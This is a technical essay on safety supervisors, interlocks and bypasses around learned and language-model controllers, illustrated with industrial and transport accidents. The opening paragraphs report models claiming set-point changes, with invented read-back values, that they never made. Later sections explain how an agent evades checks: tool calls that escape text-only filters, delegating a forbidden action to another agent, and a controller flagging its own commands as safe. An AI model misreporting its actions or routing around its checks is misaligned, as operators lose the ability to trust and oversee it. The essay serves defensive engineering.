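In 14 runs, the models brought the temperature or dew point into its target band 12 times. They sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25. Fifteen of those named a set point that was not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The models had to find out from the refusals which set point they could use, so the refusal rate does not measure how often they sent dangerous commands. In 11 cases they tried to change the chilled-water set point, which, according to the plant's documentation, should be adjusted together with another set point. Such commands seem sensible, and without the layer they would have gone straight to the plant's controller.

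The models reported their own actions less reliably than they controlled the plant. In at least four runs they reported set-point changes that they had not made. One model issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with supposed read-back values. When its reports acknowledged that the set point had not moved, they attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on these reports would have been misled, so the record of commands has to come from the safety layer.

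Limits on range and step size also do not predict what the process will do. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that writes recipes for a coating machine. The machine's control software restricts what the agent may do but has no model of the coating process, so the researchers judge the finished coating separately. In the vessel, a 185 °C ceiling on the set point would block a request for 210 °C, but not a change to the controller's gains that made the temperature overshoot.

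Gains deserve the same suspicion as set points. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) tested language models as tuners on simulated processes. The hosted models eventually succeeded in 75 to 89 per cent of the simpler cases and 77 to 79 per cent of the more complex ones. The paper advises against applying their gains in industry without verification. A safer use keeps the model out of the running plant. In *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), language models help to tune a controller in simulation, and the plant receives an ordinary PI controller, which is PID without the derivative term. Engineers can, and still must, analyse and test that controller before they install it.

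### What a language model adds to the loop

A language model inside the control loop has all the problems of a learned component and some of its own. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) compare these to faults that control engineers already know. They treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a plausible but false answer as a disturbance to the plant.

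A model's delay in deciding can be enough to cause an accident. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had language models set the power of two small heaters on a laboratory rig. Each decision took between 11 and 73 seconds, with an average of 34. Suppose the vessel is at 180 °C with the heater on full, and a model takes 34 seconds to decide to switch it off. By then the mixture is at 197 °C and will rise another 8 °C, so the correct decision comes too late.

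Delays also caused further delays. The rig kept heating while the model computed its response, so the rig's readings no longer matched the model's predictions, and the system had to prompt the model again. In a simulation that paused while the model ran, the average delay fell to 12 seconds.

Control was also worse than with a conventional PID controller. The average temperature error was about a third larger on the physical rig and about three times as large in simulation. Some of the reasoning got the physics wrong. One answer divided the power equally between the heaters although one was already hotter, and another ignored heat loss. In one example, the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. The checks could improve a command, but after a fixed number of attempts the rig received the best one available, and the checks apparently could not block it.

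Vyas and Mercangöz used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Smaller models can also run close to the plant. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for a simulated heating task and reduced the average delay to 3.84 seconds. The vessel warms by less than 2 °C in that time, which a supervisor could allow for, but a balancing pendulum needs a command every few milliseconds and would fall over.

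The trained model's actions matched an expert's rules in 91.5 per cent of steps. The system compares each of the model's actions with the one the rules give. It accepts a match, prompts the model again after a mismatch, and uses the rules' action if the mismatches continue. In the published algorithm, the plant therefore always receives the rules' action. This is as safe as the rules, but the rules could have run the plant alone, without the delay. A supervisor is useful only if it can accept a command that differs from the fallback's.

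Language models can also produce different settings from identical prompts, so Du and Chan treat the output as a random draw. Turning off the deliberate randomness does not fully solve this. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) summarises research finding that models configured to behave deterministically can still vary between runs, partly for numerical reasons. One successful test of a situation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional program.

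The hardest problem is the size of a false answer. Du and Chan write the model's settings as

*θ* = *θ*\* + *δ*

where *θ*\* is the ideal setting and *δ* is the model's error. If the control law responds smoothly to its settings, there is a constant *L* such that the resulting error in the command is at most *L* times the size of *δ*. If the inner control loop can tolerate disturbances of that size, the plant then stays near its intended state. They present this as a template for designers and not as a theorem, and identify the general lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

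The template works only if *δ* has a known limit, and nothing inside a language model supplies one. A misplaced decimal point turns 180 into 1,800. A trusted part that rejects any setting outside a fixed range does supply a limit. Du and Chan accordingly place the model in a slow upper layer that adjusts goals and constraints, while a fast, certified controller keeps the plant stable and a safety filter checks the model's outputs. (They call the model a supervisor, but it is the filter that does the supervisor's job as defined earlier.)

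The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) finds that most experiments with direct control are still run in simulation or on small rigs, not in industrial plants, and that researchers usually assess hard limits afterward instead of building them into the design.

### A reasoning model above a chemical plant

The best evidence in favour of language models comes from *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026). The study uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a benchmark. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, sits above the plant's ordinary control loops. It can change set points within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers prepared in advance, start an approved procedure, do nothing or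 order a shutdown. A validator checks each proposal against fixed limits and also tests set-point changes and reconfigurations in a simulation of the next six hours.

With the ordinary loops alone, 15 of 39 runs ended in an emergency trip. With Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39. Alhazmi then removed the simulation check, and after that the whole validator. The plant still stayed within its limits in all 39 runs both times, so the model's success did not come from a validator filtering out bad decisions. Alhazmi concludes that the results contradict the view that language models are too random to rely on in or above a safety-critical loop.

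That conclusion is fair for this benchmark, but it does not extend to a single-channel design. Even without the validator, the model could not command an actuator directly, the ordinary loops kept running, and the interlocks would have shut the plant down at its limits. A simple table of rules with the same tools also kept the plant within its limits, although it was much worse at diagnosing the fault. This suggests that the prepared protective functions were a large part of why the plant stayed within its limits. By the rule of three, 39 successes support a failure probability below about 8 per cent per run. That bound is optimistic, because the runs were 13 scenarios repeated with three patterns of sensor noise.

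Alhazmi also tested a cheaper setting of the same model and two other models. Across all four configurations, three of 156 runs ended in a trip, even though the validator had approved every action that led to it. In two of these runs, a series of individually acceptable actions gradually upset the liquid levels, and in one of those two, no intervention had been needed. The validator checked one action at a time, over a limited period, using a simulation that did not include the real disturbance. A test of the recoverable set is stricter because it has no time limit. Alhazmi leaves the plant's separate safety system in place and claims no safety integrity level for the model, which is consistent with official advice against letting language models make safety decisions.

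### Isolating the network from the hardware

Nesti and colleagues built the repaired form for a pendulum and a rover. One computer runs two sets of software, isolated by a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine's processors, memory and devices between them. The "rich" side runs the neural network on Linux, and the designers assume this side can fail or be attacked. The "safe" side runs the supervisor and the fallback, and controls the motors.

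The pendulum's network has no direct access to any device in the control loop. A cycle works as follows:

1. The safe side reads the angles of the pole and arm and calculates their speeds.
2. It sends this state to the network through a dedicated channel.
3. The network sends back a motor command through another channel.
4. The supervisor checks that the command is fresh and that the state is still recoverable.
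5. The safe side sends either the network's command or the fallback's to the motor.

The fourth step uses a single number, *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px*, where *x* contains the angles and speeds and *P* is a matrix that engineers calculate in advance from the fallback's behaviour. The number is 0 at perfect balance. The supervisor switches to the fallback when the number reaches 1, and lets the network resume only when the number has dropped below 0.1.

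The rover's safe side measures distances with a lidar, a laser scanner. As obstacles get closer, it limits the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stops the rover. Nesti and colleagues tested both machines with deliberate disturbances and faults:

| Plant | Disturbance or fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | A push on the pole | The network drove the pendulum towards instability; the fallback restored its balance and the network resumed |
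| Rover | A constant command near the top speed of 3 metres per second, towards an obstacle | The speed limits slowed the rover and prevented a collision |
| Rover | A cardboard box thrown into its path | The supervisor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Rover | A simulated attacker doubling the network's speed commands | The rover finished the course, with the limits reducing its speed near walls |

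These results support the design, with some reservations. The pendulum's slowest measured cycle took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, which leaves little time for a larger network. Its supervisor also tests only the current state, whereas a full guarantee requires predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it never caused a problem in their experiments, partly because their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious.

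The rover is less well protected at its sides. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so wide safety zones would have caused many needless stops. The designers made the side zones smaller and relied on the network normally being unable to command more than 1 metre per second, so the safety argument depends partly on the untrusted component. The rover still finished when doubled commands exceeded this speed, but one successful run does not establish the worst case. Nobody tried to break through the isolation, and three team members have a financial interest in the company that makes the hypervisor.

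### End-to-end driving

Single-channel designs are most hotly debated in self-driving cars. In end-to-end driving, one trained network turns sensor data into driving commands. Fenn and colleagues equate this with the single-channel design. More traditional systems have separate parts for perception, planning and control, and the National Academies note that any of these may use machine learning.

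The number of networks in a car, which the two sides often argue about, does not determine whether it has a supervisor. Even a chain of separate learned modules is a single channel if nothing can reject its final command. An end-to-end network gains a second channel if a trusted part checks its planned path and can stop the car instead.

Supporters of end-to-end training argue that hand-designed modules pass on only what their designers thought important. A perception module might report "pedestrian, 20 metres" and leave out that the person is looking at a phone. A network trained as a whole can use such details. Supporters can also point out that a checker needs to detect what is on the road, and may do so less well than the network. Fenn and colleagues cite a related criticism from researchers who expect the main system's perception to be better resourced and more capable than the monitor's.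 A poor checker would brake for shadows and might cause collisions.

One argument for a separate checking layer is that perception will never be perfect. The National Academies want the car to respond when its perception is uncertain, for instance by slowing down when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. If a network outputs only a steering angle and a speed, the rest of the car has no information about how uncertain that output is. A checker may only need to establish that the planned path is clear and that the car can still stop, so it does not have to be able to drive well.

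But even that is hard to specify. Fenn and colleagues point out that a monitor that receives only the network's outputs needs a definition of a safe output that doesn't depend on the network's inputs. A monitor that also receives the inputs needs its own perception system to interpret them, so the repair is less certain for a car than for the vessel.

Crash statistics alone cannot settle this. A record such as Waymo's measures the whole service, including its cars, any checking software, its choice of roads and its operating rules, so it does not show how much of the safety comes from the learned driver.

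Two fleets could have the same crash rate for different reasons. One might have a checker that rejects a dangerous path every thousand miles, while the other has no checker but a better network. Alhazmi could separate the effects of the checker and the network by rerunning the same 39 situations without the validator, but no company could responsibly do that on public roads. A developer could instead record every intervention by the checker and simulate what would have happened without it. If the simulation was accurate, those figures would measure the checker's value better than the crash rate does.

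## A supervisor that can be bypassed or overruled

Adding a supervisor to the vessel repairs the single-channel design only if every command has to pass through it. The theorem on untrusted generators called this the no-bypass assumption. A design can break it in four ways:

- The controller can overrule the supervisor, for instance by marking its own command as safe.
- A command can reach the actuator by a second route that avoids the supervisor.
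- The supervisor is switched off in some operating modes.
- The supervisor acts only when the controller reports that it is faulty.

These faults are easy to miss because a drawing of the system still shows a supervisor, and the supervisor may pass every test that engineers run on it in isolation.

### A controller that approves its own commands

Designers usually add an override because the supervisor is too cautious. Suppose the vessel's supervisor reads only the thermometer and cuts the heater at 191.5 °C, to allow for a further rise of up to 8 °C. The operator now wants to make a product that needs 195 °C, which is safe if the heater has been near idle, because the mixture would then rise only 1 °C more. The network can estimate the stored heat from extra readings, so the designers let it flag a command as safe, and the supervisor passes any flagged command. If the network flags a command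 after a spell at full power, the mixture goes from 195 to 203 °C.

*Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* describes the same arrangement in self-driving vehicles, where the controller in effect tells the safety layer "trust me, this is OK". A little set notation shows why it fails. Let *C* be the recoverable set and *S* the set of states that the supervisor accepts. A sound supervisor keeps *S* inside *C*, and it is more permissive the more of *C* it covers. Without the override, a command passes if

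next state ∈ *S*

With the override, it passes if

next state ∈ *S*, or flag = 1

A faulty network can set the flag every time. The second condition then admits every command, and *S* no longer has any effect. Moving the supervisor's threshold does not help, so this is a design fault by the test given earlier.

The designers could accept the lower temperature, or give the supervisor a sensor on the heating element and accept a more complex supervisor. An override would avoid this trade-off between permissiveness and simplicity only by making safety depend on the network, which would then need the same rigour as the supervisor.

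Under the ban, the supervisor may still use information from the controller if it can check it. In Sha's sorting example, the system accepts the fast routine's output after a simple test. The vessel's network could likewise submit its planned heater powers for the next minute, and the supervisor could test the plan against its own readings. This is acceptable as long as a false message cannot get a dangerous command through.

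### A supervisor that waits for a fault report

A supervisor can have full authority over the heater and still be useless if the controller determines when it acts. In a typical scheme of this kind, the controller tests itself, reports any fault, and sends a heartbeat, a regular pulse that shows it is running. If it reports a fault or the pulse stops, the supervisor puts the plant into a safe state. The designers build the supervisor to a recognised safety standard and argue that this makes the whole system safe.

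Their argument assumes that the controller is fail-silent, meaning it either works correctly or stops sending commands. *Command Override Anti-Pattern* explains why a heartbeat cannot establish this. The heartbeat might come from a timer interrupt, a small routine the processor runs at fixed intervals, which can keep running after much of the other software has crashed or begun to produce wrong results. In the vessel, the program that sets the heater power could freeze at 100 per cent while the heartbeat still arrived every second. The supervisor would then leave the heater on until the mixture passed 200 °C.

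Self-tests have a similar weakness, because the fault that corrupts the controller's output may also corrupt the test. Even if the supervisor runs the test, a pass shows at most that the controller is operating as designed, and the design itself may be unsafe. This is a serious limitation for a learned component. The vessel's network sets full power for a small batch in a cold room even when its processor is healthy and its weights are intact, so testing either one would not reveal the problem.

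A heartbeat is still useful because, if it stops, the supervisor can switch to the fallback before the temperature shows that anything is wrong. But even when the heartbeat is steady, the supervisor has to test the state of the vessel in every cycle. Kane and colleagues drew these lessons mainly from safety cases for self-driving ground vehicles, but nothing in the argument is specific to vehicles.

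### Order of authority

When two parts of a system can command the same actuator, the design must settle whose command takes effect. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, do this explicitly for a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone, in which language-model agents respond to equipment faults. Each command passes through four stages:

1. The ordinary control loops compute a command from the measurements and set points.
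2. The agents may change permitted set points or the production rate, or start standby equipment.
3. Eleven protective interlocks apply any override that is active.
4. The actuator carries out the result, as far as its condition allows.

Vyas and Mercangöz call the second stage "supervisory", because the agents take the place of a human operator supervising the plant. The interlocks in the third stage are the supervisor in the sense used here. In symbols,

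*u*<sub>sup</sub> = *A*<sub>sup</sub>(*u*<sub>loop</sub>, *a*)

*u*<sub>int</sub> = *A*<sub>int</sub>(*u*<sub>sup</sub>, *q*)

*u*<sub>act</sub> = *F*(*u*<sub>int</sub>, *f*)

where *u*<sub>loop</sub> is the command from the ordinary loops, *a* is the agents' request, *q* records which interlocks are active and *f* describes any equipment faults. The agents' request is an input to the interlock stage and cannot change that stage's output afterwards.

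For example, agents may set the reactor temperature anywhere between 325 and 340 kelvin. If the reactor reaches 348 kelvin, an interlock stops the heating and starts emergency cooling, whatever the agents have requested. The interlock stays active until it has received an explicit reset request and the temperature has fallen below 345 kelvin. The agents cannot change the thresholds or suppress the interlock's calculation.

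If the second and third stages changed places, the interlock would set the heater to zero and the agent's request would then set it to 60 per cent. Every component and threshold would be the same, but the interlock would no longer protect the reactor. This can happen by accident if two programs write to the same heater register and the last value written takes effect.

The order of authority also limits the harm a poor check can do at an earlier stage. *OperAItor* puts a validator between the agents and the plant, and Vyas and Mercangöz compared several kinds in 20 fault scenarios. Without any agents, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, there were 13 stops without validation, 7 when fixed rules screened the actions, and 15 when a language model judged them. A judge can cause stops by rejecting useful actions as well as by approving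 harmful ones. Bad judgments could lead to lost production, but they could not override an interlock. These figures come from a simulation that paused while the models decided, and its interlocks were designed for the benchmark rather than derived from a formal hazard study.

The fourth stage shows that authority over an actuator does not guarantee a response. For example, an interlock may command a hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault holds it at 20 per cent open.

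An order of authority in software also does not cover a route outside the software. On 23 April 2004, an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five people and injured three, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007). An operator cleaning an out-of-service reactor went to the wrong reactor and tried to open its bottom valve. The University of Michigan's *Formosa Plastics Vinyl Chloride Release* (2021) says an interlock kept the valve shut while the reactor was under pressure. The operator then attached an air hose, meant only for emergencies, whose pressure overrode the interlock. Highly flammable vinyl chloride poured onto the floor. The hose was labeled "Emergency Air" and had a fitting adapted to the valve's air connection, according to H2Tools, a hydrogen-safety website.

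The interlock had correctly kept the valve shut until the operator used the hose to bypass it. The operator made a serious mistake, but the CSB concluded that the company and the plant's previous owner had not planned adequately for the consequences of human error. Two months earlier, an operator at the same plant had bypassed a bottom-valve interlock and released a significant amount of vinyl chloride. The company decided that the interlock needed additional controls but did not act quickly enough. The hose and its fitting were as much a part of the control system as the interlock, and a review of the interlock's logic alone would have missed them.

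### Checking the text and missing the tool call

A language-model agent can have a second route even when all its commands stay in software. It produces text and also calls tools, which are programs that carry out actions such as writing a set point. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes an architecture for governing such agents, warns of a "wrapper anti-pattern", in which developers put a check around the model's output but leave the software that dispatches the tool calls unchanged. In the vessel, the model could write that it will hold the batch at 180 °C while calling the set-point tool with a value of 210. Because the wrapper checks only the text, it would approve the output, and the heater would follow the tool call.

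Besanson's architecture requires every executable action to pass at least one suitable enforcement point. This rule applies to the system's wiring, so a hidden path breaks it even if every command sent along that path is harmless. Reviewers can verify it by tracing every path the system can use to dispatch an action.

The location of the check also determines how easily an agent can avoid it. Besanson considers instructions in the prompt weak because the model may ignore them. Code in the software that plans and dispatches actions is better, although the agent may find a way around it. A tool that rejects bad values is stronger still. The strongest check is outside the agent's process, for example in a network gateway or in access rules that the agent cannot change.

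Several agents together can also create a route that none of them has alone. Suppose the vessel's language model may not write set points but can ask a maintenance agent that may. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. One remedy is to make the second agent inherit the first one's prohibitions. Another is to carry out each action with only the permissions that every member of the chain has:

auth<sub>*k*</sub> = authority(*p*₀) ∩ authority(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

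Here *p*₀ is the person who made the original request and *p*₁ to *p*<sub>*k*</sub> are the agents that handled it. Passing a task along can then remove permissions but never add any.

Besanson tested these ideas in a simulation of a purchasing agent that needs approval for orders above €50,000. In runs of 1,000 orders, an average of 26.8 violations went through when the system checked orders only afterwards, 19.4 with a filter on the model's output, and none with a check before dispatch. The simulation assumed that the filter would catch a quarter of the violations, so its result is not evidence about real filters. A more informative result is that a simple if/else rule at the dispatch point stopped all these violations, as the full architecture did. This suggests that for a rule this simple, the position of the check matters more than its sophistication. When Besanson made the enforcement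 fail 5 per cent of the time, an average of 1.2 violations went through, roughly 5 per cent of the original 26.8. The theorem on untrusted generators predicts this pattern when a fraction of commands bypasses the supervisor.

Besanson accepts output filtering where the model can only generate text. It becomes inadequate when the developers give the model a tool.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a braking system that might have prevented the crash was switched off. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a 2017 Volvo XC90. The car also had Volvo's City Safety, which warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not react. City Safety worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's computer took over.

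The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the pedestrian; the system classified her as a vehicle |
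| 5.2 | 44.6 | The system reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system predicted a collision and began a one-second pause |
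| 0.2 | 40.5 | The pause ended; an alert sounded and the system began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a supervisor that waited for a fault report would not have acted either.

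The first relevant design decision was to disable City Safety under computer control. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module could not assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands. The second problem is a missing order of authority, and the companies dealt with it by disabling one of the systems. Both problems were solvable. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities, and City Safety then stayed on during computer control.

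Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. City Safety avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

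Uber had also chosen to add the one-second pause, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the pause began, so the system could not have reached full permitted braking even without the pause. When the pause ended, the system calculated that it could not avoid the collision within these limits. It was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it began to slow gently.

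Finally, Uber made the operator the main protection in an emergency. The system gave no alert when the pause began, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and a phone in the car was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to start reacting. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier. (The limits of human monitoring are a subject in themselves.)

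All three were design decisions because they applied whenever the computer was driving, and every part behaved as its designers had specified. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. Uber's test cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded involved a test car hitting a person. Uber could not have learned from this record how the system would respond when the computer misjudged a pedestrian and the operator was not looking.

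The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It separately found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities".

There is also a case for putting the controller first, because better software would probably have saved the pedestrian. In a simulation by Uber, a later version of its software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber wrote that version after learning from the crash which mistake to correct, while City Safety was already in the car and did not depend on Uber's classification of the pedestrian.

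### Bypasses for maintenance

Some bypasses are legitimate. Replacing the supervisor's thermometer interrupts its readings, and a well-designed supervisor will respond by cutting the heater. Without a bypass, every such job would require a shutdown. Shutdowns are also dangerous, because the plant has to start up again and pass through conditions that operators seldom see. Some interlocks also block start-up. For example, an interlock that trips a pump when there is no flow will keep the pump from starting, because there can be no flow until the pump runs.

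The explosion during a restart at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in West Virginia in August 2008 shows how a bypass can become normal practice. A vessel called the residue treater heated waste containing the insecticide methomyl to break it down. Interlocks were supposed to keep methomyl out until operators had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it to a minimum safe temperature. The CSB (2009) found that the heater was too small to reach this temperature, so operators defeated at least two interlocks and fed methomyl into the cooler vessel, relying on the heat of its decomposition to supply the last few degrees. This made it much easier to add too much methomyl and cause a runaway reaction. The CSB later named intentionally overriding the interlocks as a principal cause of the accident.

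Three conditions help to keep a maintenance bypass from turning into a permanent one: a time limit, an alarm and substitute protection.

The reason for a time limit is partly arithmetical. Suppose a supervisor is bypassed for a fraction *b* of the time, with nothing in its place, and dangerous situations are equally likely at any moment. However well it works the rest of the time, it cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of

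1/*b*

The pressure valve in the IEC's example has to reduce risk by a factor of 150. Even a perfect valve could therefore be out of service for at most 1/150 of the year, or about 58 hours. A real valve also fails occasionally, so its limit is lower. A limit calculated this way is too high for a plant like Bayer's, where operators bypassed the interlocks during start-up, when they were most likely to need them. The supervisor should also return to service automatically when the time is up, unless someone renews the bypass.

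An alarm that stays on throughout the bypass shows the next shift that the supervisor is out of action. But the alarm alone cannot prevent misuse. According to the CSB, managers and engineers at Bayer already knew about the longstanding practice.

Substitute protection has to cover the same danger as the supervisor it replaces. While the technician changes the vessel's thermometer, the operator could lock the heater off or use a second thermometer with its own cut-out. Uber's arrangement in Tempe did not meet this condition, because the computer's limited braking and a single operator did not match what City Safety could do. The bypass also had no time limit, since City Safety was off whenever the computer drove.

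The controller must not be able to operate the bypass. If the vessel's network can request maintenance mode, it can overrule the supervisor, and the time limit only means it has to repeat the request each time the mode expires. A physical key switch beside the vessel avoids this.

At Bayer, the heater could not bring the vessel to its starting temperature with the interlocks working, so the plant could not run as designed. Stricter rules for bypasses would not have been enough, because the operators also needed a larger heater.

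## A supervisor that fails together with what it supervises

Even a supervisor that nothing can bypass may fail when the plant needs it. Suppose the vessel's network and supervisor read the same thermometer, and it sticks at 150 °C while a batch is heating at full power. The network keeps the heater at 100 per cent, which is the right command for a mixture at 150 °C. The supervisor adds 0.5 °C for the next second and 8 °C for stored heat, gets 158.5 °C and approves the command. Both programs are working correctly on a false reading, but the real temperature keeps climbing by 0.5 °C a second, so the vessel leaves the recoverable set after 84 seconds and passes 200 °C after 100.

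Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more parts meant to back each other up. Here the cause is a shared sensor. The controller and supervisor may also share software, a computer or power supply, or the data and models they use to represent the plant.

Wan and colleagues proved a bound for untrusted generators that includes such failures in Γ, the probability that the true state is ever outside the supervisor's estimated range. The bound still holds for a vessel with one thermometer, but Γ is at least the probability that the thermometer is wrong by more than the supervisor allows for.

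### The beta factor

Suppose two protective channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the channel has to act. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

The beta-factor model is the simplest correction for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both. If *p* is the probability that one channel fails on demand, then

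*P*(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as it would if the two failed independently.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the first term, so making both channels ten times as reliable reduces the joint failure rate about tenfold. The same improvement would reduce it about a hundredfold if the channels were independent. A third channel of the same kind adds almost no protection in this model, because the shared cause disables all three. To bring the first term down to one in a million without making the channels more reliable, the designer would have to cut β from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent by changing what the channels share.

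Engineers rarely know β precisely because joint failures are too rare to count in a single plant. They usually estimate it by judging how separate and how different the channels are. The beta-factor model also suits two similar channels better than it suits a neural network and a small supervisor. For that pair, it is more useful to list the causes that could disable both and estimate how likely each one is.

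### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157.

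Both aircraft had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to Fortune (2020), it was meant to make the MAX feel the same to pilots as the previous generation of 737s. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

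The review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA (2020), describes how one bad sensor could cause a loss of control:

1. The sensor gives a false, high angle of attack.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser by a fixed amount, which pushes the nose down.
3. The pilot raises the nose with the electric trim switch and then releases the switch.
4. The release resets MCAS. Five seconds later, with the sensor still reading high, MCAS moves the stabiliser again.
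5. Each movement starts from wherever the stabiliser already is, so several of them can add up to more than the pilots can counter with the elevator, the surface that the control column moves.

During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that each activation could move the stabiliser further than in the original design. Each movement was limited, but repeated activations could add up to more than the pilots could counter.

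MCAS depended on one sensor, which made that sensor a single point of failure. The pilots were the backup, but the same bad sensor that activated MCAS also made it harder for them to work out what was wrong, so the result was a common-cause failure. The sensor produced several other effects on the flight deck, and the FAA found that neither crew could effectively manage these along with the moving stabiliser. Boeing had intended every MAX to show a message when the two sensors disagreed, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

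Boeing also followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would react within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the Indonesian investigators. They found that this assumption did not hold when MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing already had evidence against it from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation, as Fortune reports from the House investigation.

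The original fault was an ordinary repair error that left the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor miscalibrated, and nobody noticed. The investigators could not establish that anyone had tested the sensor properly after installing it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, so the single sensor alone does not explain the crash. Better maintenance would have made a bad reading less likely, but any that still occurred would have had the same effect.

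After the repairs, MCAS uses both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. A new monitor across the two flight control computers shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the sensor values are also compared after the computers have processed them, so the comparison catches processing errors too.

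If the two sensors disagree, the system cannot determine which is right, so it switches MCAS off. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The vessel could similarly use two thermometers and cut the heater when they disagree. A plant that cannot do without the function needs a third sensor to settle the disagreement.

### The program that checked itself

The Therac-25 had the same problem inside its software, which replaced many hardware interlocks. In the earlier Therac-20, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it, and independent circuits monitored the electron-beam scanning. Leveson and Turner report that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start.

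One program therefore set up the machine, checked the set-up and turned on the beam. A single programmer wrote it over several years, starting from an older model's software. One task ran the treatment, while others checked the prescription and the machine's settings and passed on the results through shared variables. The program did not properly coordinate access to these variables, so the result could depend on which task ran first. Such errors, called race conditions, played an important part in the accidents. The checks used the same computer, scheduler and memory as the treatment.

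AECL missed this dependence in its March 1983 safety analysis. It excluded residual software errors, arguing that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It then put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, without justification. In terms of the beta-factor formula, AECL had estimated a small independent term and left out the shared one.

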